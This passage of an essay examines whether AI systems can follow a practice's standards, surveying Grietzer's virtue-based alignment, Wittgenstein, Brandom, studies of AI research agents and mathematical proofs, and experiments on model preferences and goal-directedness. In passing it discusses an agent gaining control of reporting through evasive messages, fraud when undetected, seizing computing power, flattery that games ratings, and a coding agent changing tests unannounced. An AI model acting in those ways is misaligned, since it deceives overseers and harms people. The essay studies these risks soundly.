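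Even with the low limit, the rule has a weakness. Suppose the agent could get control of the reporting through twenty slightly evasive messages instead of one big lie. Each message has an honesty of 0.95 and keeps the million later reports possible, so it scores 9.5 + 3.0, or 12.5, which is higher than the full report's score each time. Grietzer could reply that his ratings apply to whole computations as well as to single actions, so the plan behind the messages should get a low rating. That would solve the problem only if the rater can recognise the plan.

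### Imitating a practitioner

Someone who simply wanted as much good mathematics as possible could read Grietzer, agree that excellent work is the best way to get it, and behave like any other mathematician. Grietzer concedes that we can describe any way of acting, including his own, as maximising some utility function, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. For him, the difference lies in how the agent deliberates. His typical goal-pursuer cares how the world turns out and hardly at all about which actions she herself performs.

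Grietzer also doubts that the goal-pursuer's goal makes sense. If Aristotle's philosophy is among the best there has been, should the goal-pursuer fill the universe with separate civilisations that each reproduce ancient Greek philosophy? If not, is it because repeats count for less, or because long traditions count for more? Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A working philosopher doesn't need to answer them, because she only has to compare the ways her work might affect the philosophy that already exists.

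This is a good reason to think that "the most philosophy" isn't what philosophers want. Someone could still build a machine with an arbitrary answer to these questions, and the machine might pursue it very efficiently.

A more practical difference appears when cheating would serve the goal. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would sometimes turn to fraud and propaganda, each on behalf of whatever she believed to be true. Scientists who promote science scientifically have to persuade one another with evidence, which gives the others a chance to show that they are wrong. A clever goal-pursuer might see the benefits of this and resolve never to cheat. But if she keeps the resolution only for those benefits, she has a reason to break it whenever she is sure that she is right and that nobody will find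 out. In ordinary circumstances, the imitator and the real practitioner will act much the same, as Grietzer's own condition implies. To tell them apart, we would have to look at unusual cases, as MacIntyre might by leaving the child alone with the chessboard.

### Where mathematics stops

An AI mathematician that cares only about doing excellent mathematics won't use bribery to influence the field, but it may still want more computers to do mathematics with. Grietzer asks whether a human mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. He asks the same about an AI system that opens a programming tool, searches for new papers or "harvests Earth for compute" (computing power).

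He thinks mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude the last of these, but he admits the issue is complicated. The standards of mathematics, at least, don't seem to exclude it. A proof found on stolen computers is as valid as any other and may be as elegant. Other mathematicians would object to the theft as citizens or as owners of computers, but they would have no mathematical reason to reject the proof.

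Grietzer's solution is to pair each practice with support practices, which provide from outside what it needs. Examples include coaching athletes, raising money for research and teaching the public about art. Each support practice has its own standards for how to help without taking over. A good couples' therapist, for example, is closely involved in a relationship but is not a partner in it. Grietzer thinks AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend or as they should, ought to be mainly a theory of how to support practices well.

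But standards for helping a couple don't necessarily protect anyone else. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist that looks after a couple's marriage on Mars and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better. One might ask it to support the flourishing of humanity as a whole, but he doubts that this would still be a recognisable practice. He turns instead to virtues such as kindness, honesty and respect, which apply to everything an agent does, so a kind therapist would leave the Earth alone.

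So kindness, rather than anything about therapy or mathematics, ultimately prevents the agent from seizing computing power. Its idea of kindness would have to stay reliable in situations very unlike any in its training. One reader argues in a comment on the LessWrong post *Aligning to Virtues* that developers who could make virtues that reliable could probably also train an AI system to value humanity in the way people want. If so, Grietzer would still have to show that virtues are easier to train.

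### Why training might produce such agents

Grietzer thinks training tends to strengthen behaviour that leads to more of the same. If an honest act succeeds and creates further opportunities for honesty, reinforcement learning will strengthen the habit each time. When a system pursues a goal, its means can more easily turn against that goal. Grietzer imagines a democratic government that sets up a secret police to kill opponents of democracy and increases the force's budget whenever it reports finding one. The police may become powerful enough to distort the government's own aims. AI researchers worry that, similarly, a part of a trained system that was useful for the system's goal could come to pursue a different one. Grietzer thinks honesty is less vulnerable because the same standard can apply to every part of a system as well as to the whole.

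He lists several conditions for this to work in training. Rewarding honesty in familiar cases would have to make a system more honest in new ones. The system would also need ways to gain influence through the activity itself. An ambitious actor, for example, can start in a regional theatre and impress better and better directors, instead of becoming President of the United States and using her fame to get good parts. A system would have to be able to grow more capable without losing the quality being trained, as a kind engineering manager can learn to manage better while staying kind. Finally, developers would have to be able to use the trained system to build a better measure of that quality, and then repeat the process.

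These are reasonable conditions to test, but Grietzer reports no experiments on them. Grietzer also acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves, as virtues can. A chatbot whose flattery earns it high ratings in training, for example, will promote more flattery by flattering. Whether training produces honesty or flattery will then depend on whether the people or programs giving the ratings can tell the difference.

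### Whether a machine could care about chess

A child who plays for sweets might come to love the game, but we can't assume that a model in training starts with an external good in view, still less that it later replaces this with an internal one. The child wants the sweets before she starts and eats them afterwards, whereas a model never collects its reward.

We could stop giving the child sweets and see if she keeps playing. This would be good evidence, because we already know that she can enjoy things and that chess takes time she could spend on something else. A chess program will also keep playing when its training rewards stop, but it would do so whether or not it enjoyed anything, because its settings stay as training left them. Refusing to cheat isn't much better evidence, because a system that followed the two-term rule would often refuse, and the rule doesn't require it to feel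 anything about honesty.

MacIntyre distinguishes two kinds of internal good. A program can realise at least part of the first by producing an excellent game of chess, which players can benefit from studying, as cricketers benefited from Grace's batting. The second is the good of living as a chess player, which a program could have only if it had a life in which chess could matter. MacIntyre was writing about human virtues, so it would be unfair to treat his definition of a practice, which mentions only human activity and human powers, as a considered verdict on machines. His claim that people recognise internal goods only through experience is more relevant. If a program has no experience of playing, it can't recognise them in that way, however well it plays.

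Grietzer's argument is about how an AI system would choose what to do, not whether it would enjoy mathematics, and his mathematician could be an agent to which nothing matters. The agent does care about things in a weaker sense, which is that it reliably gives them weight in its choices. That might be enough to make the agent trustworthy, but it would not give the agent what MacIntyre hopes the child will find.

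### Aligning AI to a role

Other researchers want to replace goals with standards without requiring an AI system to be a practitioner. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that AI systems should maximally satisfy people's preferences. They point out that preferences change, depend on context and leave out much of what people mean by their values. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility. In their view, an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards.

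This resembles Grietzer's idea that a therapist or coach has duties that come with the job. But MacIntyre gives the authority to judge a practice to people who have learned it, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would include people affected by an AI system who know nothing about its work. Including them seems right for a coding agent. Experienced programmers are the best judges of whether its code is elegant, but the customers whose data it handles should also have a say in what it may do. If AI companies set the standards alone, MacIntyre's worry about institutions and money would apply.

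*Aligning to Virtues* is closer to Grietzer. It argues that AI systems with goals will seek power to achieve them, that fixed rules are too rigid, and that obedient systems will do harm for whoever controls them. It recommends virtues such as integrity and kindness instead, partly because people agree about them more. Another commenter replies that people agree on the words but not on how to apply them, and would prefer the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration to be someone who thinks hard about whether planes crash. An honest regulator who cared about passengers would think hard about that too, but the commenter is right that a list of virtues won't by itself tell a regulator, or a coding agent, what to do.

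Role standards can be more specific. A company could require its coding agent never to change a test without telling the programmer, and could check whether it complied. The agent could meet this standard without caring about programming, just as a temporary worker can do a job well with no interest in the firm.

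## Whether machines can follow a practice's standards

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates has three complaints about writing. A written speech looks intelligent, but anyone who asks it a question only gets the same words again. It can't choose its readers, so it reaches people who will misunderstand it. And when somebody attacks it unfairly, its author has to defend it. A recipe book has all three faults. A cook with lumpy batter can reread the page, but she won't find out what she did wrong.

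The first complaint, that a text can't answer questions, largely doesn't apply to a language model, because the cook can describe the lumps and get advice about them. The second, that a text can't choose what to say to whom, applies only in part, since a model can explain batter differently to a child and to a chef, and developers can train it to refuse some requests. The third, that a text can't defend itself, is harder to dismiss. If the cook says the advice was bad, the model can produce reasons for it. But if she insists, and it then produces equally fluent reasons against the advice, it hasn't defended anything. And if the advice makes her guests ill, they will look to the company behind the model to answer for it.

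Some sociologists think that only people perform practices, while others count washing machines as co-performers. They disagree about what a performer does that a material doesn't. Socrates' complaints suggest that a performer can answer for what it does. To do that, it would have to treat the practice's standards as applying to it, not just behave as they require.

### The pupil who adds two

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, he sincerely replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too.

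Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't another interpretation of it. People show this grasp in what they do and in what they call right and wrong in particular cases. Following a rule is therefore a practice, and someone can think he is following a rule when he isn't.

Conforming to a rule requires much less than following one. Planets conform to the laws of motion without following them. When Mercury's orbit turned out to differ slightly from the predicted one, the mistake was in the theory, and physicists eventually corrected it. The pupil has made a mistake himself and can come to see it.

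We can't tell from a machine's record of correct results which side of this line it is on. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to change a test without telling the programmer, and the agent obeys a thousand times. Then it runs a tool that tidies up every file, including the tests. Has it changed a test? A programmer who understood why the rule exists would probably mention the tidying if it could affect a result. The agent's earlier obedience is consistent with both her understanding of the rule and a much cruder one.

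### Taking responsibility for a claim

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains what it is to follow a standard in terms of what people owe one another when they speak. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't be green.

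On Brandom's account, someone who makes an assertion commits herself to what follows from it, allows others to rely on it, and owes them reasons if they challenge it. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments. If a passenger says the train leaves from platform 4 but can't say why she thinks so, the others stop treating her as entitled to the claim.

Language models are much better than the parrot at working out what follows from what, but it is less clear who undertakes the commitments. A model may tell one user that the train leaves from platform 4 and another that it leaves from platform 5, usually without access to the first conversation during the second. We could avoid the contradiction by keeping a separate score of commitments for each conversation, but then the speaker would exist only until the conversation ended, and nobody could be held to the claim afterwards. Brandom's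 theory doesn't require a speaker to be biological, since commitments exist because participants treat one another as having them, but it does require a speaker to last long enough to be held to its commitments.

### Users who finish the job

The British sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divide actions into two kinds in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). People perform mimeomorphic actions by repeating more or less the same movements, as a golfer tries to do with her swing. Polimorphic actions, such as greeting someone, take different forms depending on the social situation. A person who said "Good morning, how are you?" to the same colleague every time they passed in the corridor would soon seem to be mocking him. Machines can perform mimeomorphic actions by copying the movements, but Collins thinks polimorphic actions require an understanding that people get by living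 in a society.

Collins explains the apparent success of machines at the second kind partly by repair, the work that users do without noticing. If a man who is 69 inches tall multiplies by 2.54 to get his height in centimetres, his calculator shows 175.26. The man tells his tailor 175, because he knows that nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. We say that the calculator converted his height, although he did the rounding. Collins compares such machines to an artificial heart, which can replace a real one only because the rest of the body makes up for its defects.

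One test he proposed for understanding was to copy-edit a passage in which some of the spelling mistakes are deliberate. Language models now do this easily, so either he drew the boundary in the wrong place or the models have absorbed more social understanding from text than he expected. His claim about repair has held up better, because we can ask how much the users of any machine still have to correct.

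### Whether chatbots assert anything

Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "The last train leaves at 23.40". In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take seriously the idea that this is an assertion, because people treat such answers much as they treat being told something, but they also think the objections are weighty. Butlin, whose theory allows some chatbots to be agents, raises one of these objections with Emanuel Viebahn in *AI Assertion*. They argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter when it gets things wrong. Training for accuracy might give a chatbot's outputs this function, but they deny that current chatbots can be sanctioned.

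Williams and Bayne call what chatbots do proto-assertion. They compare chatbots with small children, whose parents treat "Doggy!" as a claim, and correct it, before the child can take full responsibility for claims. They reject the idea that the company makes the assertion through its chatbot, because perhaps nobody at the company has a view about the train. They also reject the idea that users are playing along with a fiction, because a traveller who runs for the train isn't pretending.

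Comparing a chatbot to a child is helpful, but the child has the stronger claim to follow a practice's standards. Her parents' corrections gradually turn her into someone who can answer for what she says, whereas a user's correction usually affects a chatbot only until the conversation ends.

A court can decide who must pay for a chatbot's false statement without deciding whether the chatbot or the company made the statement. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

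### Recognising a robot

People might make a machine answerable by treating it as a participant. *Robot Rulez!?* rejects the idea that social practices consist of following rules, and distinguishes loose practices from rigid ones. A dinner conversation is loose, since guests can take it somewhere new. A robot at the table might make the conversation more rigid, for instance if guests kept to remarks the robot could handle. The guests would face a different problem if the robot did take the conversation somewhere new, because they might have to recognise it as a co-author of the practice, or even as a person.

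Something like this has already happened in Go, where professionals play opening moves that they learned from programs. That would make the programs participants if participating only meant changing what others accept as good play. But *Robot Rulez!?* is concerned with reciprocal recognition, and Go programs don't treat professionals as people who could show them to be wrong. Recognition by the professionals alone is weak evidence that the programs are participants, because children also recognise teddy bears as guests at tea.

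### A nice teenager

Aristotle thought that acting well sometimes requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no machine can have it. They grant for the sake of argument that training could give a machine good habits, so that it would resemble a nice teenager who wants to do the right thing and usually does.

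The teenager struggles when considerations conflict. In one of Groff and Symons's examples, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to see a band he has wanted to see all his life. The teenager insists that a promise is a promise, while a wise adult might see that this one can be broken. Developers could train a machine to keep promises and also to care about people's lifelong wishes, but something would have to decide between the two. A third round of training might do that, but they ask whether its results would need ranking too.

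This is the regress that Wittgenstein's teacher faced, and it arises for people as much as for machines. Wittgenstein's answer was that training in a practice can enable someone to go on correctly without another rule. Groff and Symons also think that people cultivate practical wisdom over time. So the regress doesn't explain why upbringing can produce wisdom but machine training can't.

Groff and Symons also argue that no set of rules covers every situation, whereas a machine can act only on rules or on probabilities derived from its training examples. But the arithmetic that produces a model's answer isn't a rule about promises and geraniums, and neither is a description of a person's neurons. Groff and Symons would reply that wisdom, in people or in machines, is a power that no regular sequence of events could capture. They acknowledge that this requires a metaphysics in which not everything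 reduces to regularities. Anyone who accepts that metaphysics has a reason to accept their conclusion, which no experiment could overturn. Those who don't accept it can still test how well machines judge, and when designing such tests it is useful to know, as Groff and Symons point out, that habit or luck can produce the right act in an easy case.

### Two rejected papers

Research is a good test case because researchers have to decide what is worth doing as well as do it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days,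 $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The reviewers gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments. They were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results to reach a better conclusion, and the agents dropped attractive claims that failed a test. But one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both agents gave up promising ideas too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets.

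The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, though each had more than half of its model budget left at the end. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

The study tests output and judgement, and the agents did badly on both. Like the nice teenager, they could get a list of everything wrong with a paper without seeing which fault was fatal. The study tests answerability only slightly, because the agents received objections but faced no consequences for answering badly.

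Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The agents also had no option to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same faults. Stronger models have come out since. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #194* that many people sharply revised their forecasts in November after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how fast AI research is accelerating. But acceleration alone wouldn't show that the agents' judgement had improved, because research can also speed up when agents do the engineering and people choose what to pursue.

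### Seven hundred manuscripts and a proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Some came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof.

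The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. It withdrew the three because a sign error in one also affected the other two. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI thus acted as what Plato calls the father of a text, who has to help it because it cannot help itself.

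Readers also had to make up for unclear writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as an editor. Another manuscript took 49 pages to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

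The release mainly tests the model's output. It would also provide some evidence about the model's judgement if the model had chosen its own questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that it had, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, but the company didn't reply when a magazine asked.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the real hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution,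 still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

A machine has helped to meet mathematics' strictest standard of correctness, but that alone doesn't make it a mathematician. Lean's checker follows the rules of logic more strictly than any person, yet nobody thinks it does mathematics the way Alpöge does. Finding a proof takes far more judgement than checking one, and Alpöge gives Claude a good deal of the credit. In IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he attributes a specific choice in the argument to Claude and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But the two worked together for months, so the result doesn't show how well Claude would have judged alone.

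De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. A proof should also be intelligible, so that others can share its ideas and check it for themselves. The Riemann proof did not meet this standard when it appeared. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

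This is a fair criticism of the proof, but it doesn't show that only people can be mathematicians. Alpöge admits that he hasn't mastered some of its mathematics, and he is still a mathematician. The proof may also become easier to read. It soon shrank to about 76,000 lines, though reports disagree about who shortened it. Zvi, in *AI #196*, says that Anthropic used Claude, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians. If Claude did it, a machine has begun the repairs that Collins expected of users, though a shorter program is still not an explanation. Alpöge has promised an explanation, and he is the one other mathematicians will question about it.

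### Who found the enzyme

In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, and one noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that, according to the records, Claude recognised the repeats by reading the sequences directly.

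Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it for code and drafts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material in training. Anthropic denies having trained Claude on user transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

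The finding is preliminary, since nobody yet knows what the system does. It is still a more interesting test of judgement than the argument about credit suggests, because an agent can't judge what is interesting just by applying a rule. If Claude independently picked out something that experts had thought worth four years of work, its judgement agreed with theirs, even though they got there first. The agreement would show much less if the findings of Mestre's group had reached the model. As for who answers for the finding, Mestre complained to Anthropic, and Anthropic replied.

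### What would count for and against

OpenAI's sign error suggests an experiment in which someone tells the system that wrote the manuscripts only about the error in the first one. If the system keeps track of its commitments, it should trace the error into the other two, withdraw or repair them, and leave the rest alone. The tester should also send it confident but wrong objections, because a system that accepts every objection follows the standards of mathematics no better than one that accepts none. The correction should still affect the system's work on a different problem a month later, without a reminder.

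If a machine succeeded in experiments like this over many unfamiliar cases, that would be good evidence that it was a practitioner. It would also be good evidence if it abandoned a failing project while it still had time for a better one, or produced results that experts could use without first sorting and rewriting them. It would count against a machine if it answered fatal objections with caveats, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did, if it defended whichever side the user preferred, or if its record looked good only because people had thrown away the failures. None of this would persuade someone who defines practices as things people do with their bodies, or who shares Groff and Symons' metaphysics.

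Whether a system answers for its errors also depends on the arrangements people make. A journal could record a system's errors under the system's own name and stop accepting its papers if there were too many. If the system then checked its proofs more carefully because of its record, it would come closer to meeting Butlin and Viebahn's second condition. If the only effect were that its developer lost business and retrained it, the developer would still answer for the errors.

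## What tests of AI systems show about their goals and values

Recent experiments have tested whether language models' choices are stable enough to count as goals or values. The models' answers can change with the wording of a question, which raises doubts about whether they care about what they choose. Someone can prefer tea in the morning and coffee after lunch, but if her choice depended on which drink the menu listed first, we would doubt that she cared about either. Stability matters most to people who think that goals are patterns in behaviour, since a pattern has to survive some change in circumstances. People who think that a goal also requires consciousness, a life to maintain or learning from rewards could accept all the results without concluding that the models have goals.

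### Choices that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and five proprietary language models on their preferences among 500 outcomes. A model might have to choose between receiving a kayak and seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and it could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options in case a model simply favoured one letter.

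The researchers first looked for cycles in the models' preferences. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot should not prefer a parrot to a kayak. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single set of utilities. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

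P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the kayak's average is 1 higher than the horse's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 4, this falls to 69%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others, and the predictions were better for larger models.

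The ranking also predicted some of the answers that models gave in their own words. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire in a certain museum, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. They also changed little when the questions came in the middle of long records of software repairs. However, this didn't test the preferences during a long task, because the models never had to keep to a preference while working towards something else.

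Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Dennett's idea of a real pattern partly supports this conclusion. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a large model's choices among them can be predicted fairly well from an average and a variance for each outcome, which is a much shorter description than a list of every choice. But ranking outcomes isn't enough to have a goal, since someone can prefer one football team to another and never do anything to help it win.

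The larger models' rankings also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If so, people who see language models as a cultural technology can explain the rankings as a summary of what human writers tend to prefer.

### When the model may decline to choose

Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing it to choose had contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, using two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

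Their other experiments used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked the models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. They also had the models compare 600 pairs of job cover letters. In some pairs, one letter had an individualist tone and the other a collectivist one. The ratings shifted when the models had to give reasons first, and on some dimensions when the prompt cast the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

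The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues reproduced the unequal treatment of countries when they forced GPT-4o to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings held when they changed the wording but kept the forced choice, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the available answers and used a different method to calculate the preferences. Khan and colleagues also say that their work does not show such tests to be fundamentally invalid.

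The disagreement is about how to interpret the results. Mazeika and colleagues write of "deeply ingrained biases", while Khan and colleagues think that a model largely constructs its answers in response to how people ask. An appendix to *Utility Engineering* reports that when models had no clear preference, they tended to pick the same letter whichever outcome it stood for: GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns this habit into a 50–50 split, so the method can detect indifference even without a neutral option. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries in this way, the averaging should have removed its ranking of them.

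GPT-4o seems to have a disposition to favour certain countries when it must choose, but this disposition doesn't govern its answers when it is allowed to decline. Anyone who thinks that goals and values are patterns in behaviour can accept that GPT-4o favours some countries in forced choices and still reject the broader claim that it values some lives more than others. The narrower claim could still matter a great deal, for example if a program had to allocate the last bed in a hospital and couldn't answer "No preference".

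Models also seem to choose between options more consistently than they put numbers on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models questions such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. These were judgements about a user's preferences, so they are not evidence that the models lack preferences of their own. But they are a reason not to assume that a model that is coherent in one format will be coherent in another.

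### Whether preferences affect the work

People usually put more effort into something if they want what it will bring. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for the same effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices to work out how it ranked outcomes, such as saving the lives of members of various species or adopting various policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back for testing.

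Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, sometimes one that the model ranked highly and sometimes one that it ranked low. A panel of other language models then compared a piece written for one kind of outcome with a piece written for the other, without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt, partly to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice.

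| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the writing from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds a highly ranked outcome | Winning funds a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

If the change made no difference, the figure would be 50%. Only the first result is statistically indistinguishable from that. The models often wrote better when the prompt told them to try, but they did not write better for the sake of outcomes they had said they preferred.

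The models wrote worse for harmful causes even though those were imaginary too, which weakens the objection that the models knew the sponsor was imaginary. A better objection is that good professionals don't let such preferences affect their work. A translator who prefers whales to owls should translate just as well for an owl charity. If the models had learned this standard, they might have real preferences and still get the result in the first row. Even then, the preferences would not function as goals in this kind of work. On the behavioural account, the ranking is a pattern in what the models choose when offered a choice, and it need not extend to everything else they do.

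Other research also found gaps between models' statements and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares asking models for their preferences with inferring preferences from their earlier choices, as ways to predict what they will do when outcomes are uncertain. The inferred preferences described later actions substantially better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites one study that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their choices, and another in which different models stated almost the same values but often did not act in line with them.

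*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) follows ten broad human values from what a model says it values, through its written reasoning, to what it says in a dialogue. This helps locate where a gap opens between the model's stated values and its dialogue, since it can distinguish a value that the model never considered from one that it considered and then dropped. A developer who only wants a model to realise honesty would still need to find such gaps, even if they don't care whether the model holds honesty as its own value.

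### Effort towards a given goal

In all these experiments, researchers tried to discover preferences that the models already had. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead gave models a goal and measured whether they used their abilities to pursue it. The formal measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues separate them by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved:

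goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. Given how accurately the model can measure, it would average 17 cm if it tried its best. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so it scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it has.

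Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Measurements were unreliable, but the models could repeat them. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model every part of a task separately, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what it could do. They then gave it the whole task.

Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block once and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.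 Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use its abilities fully.

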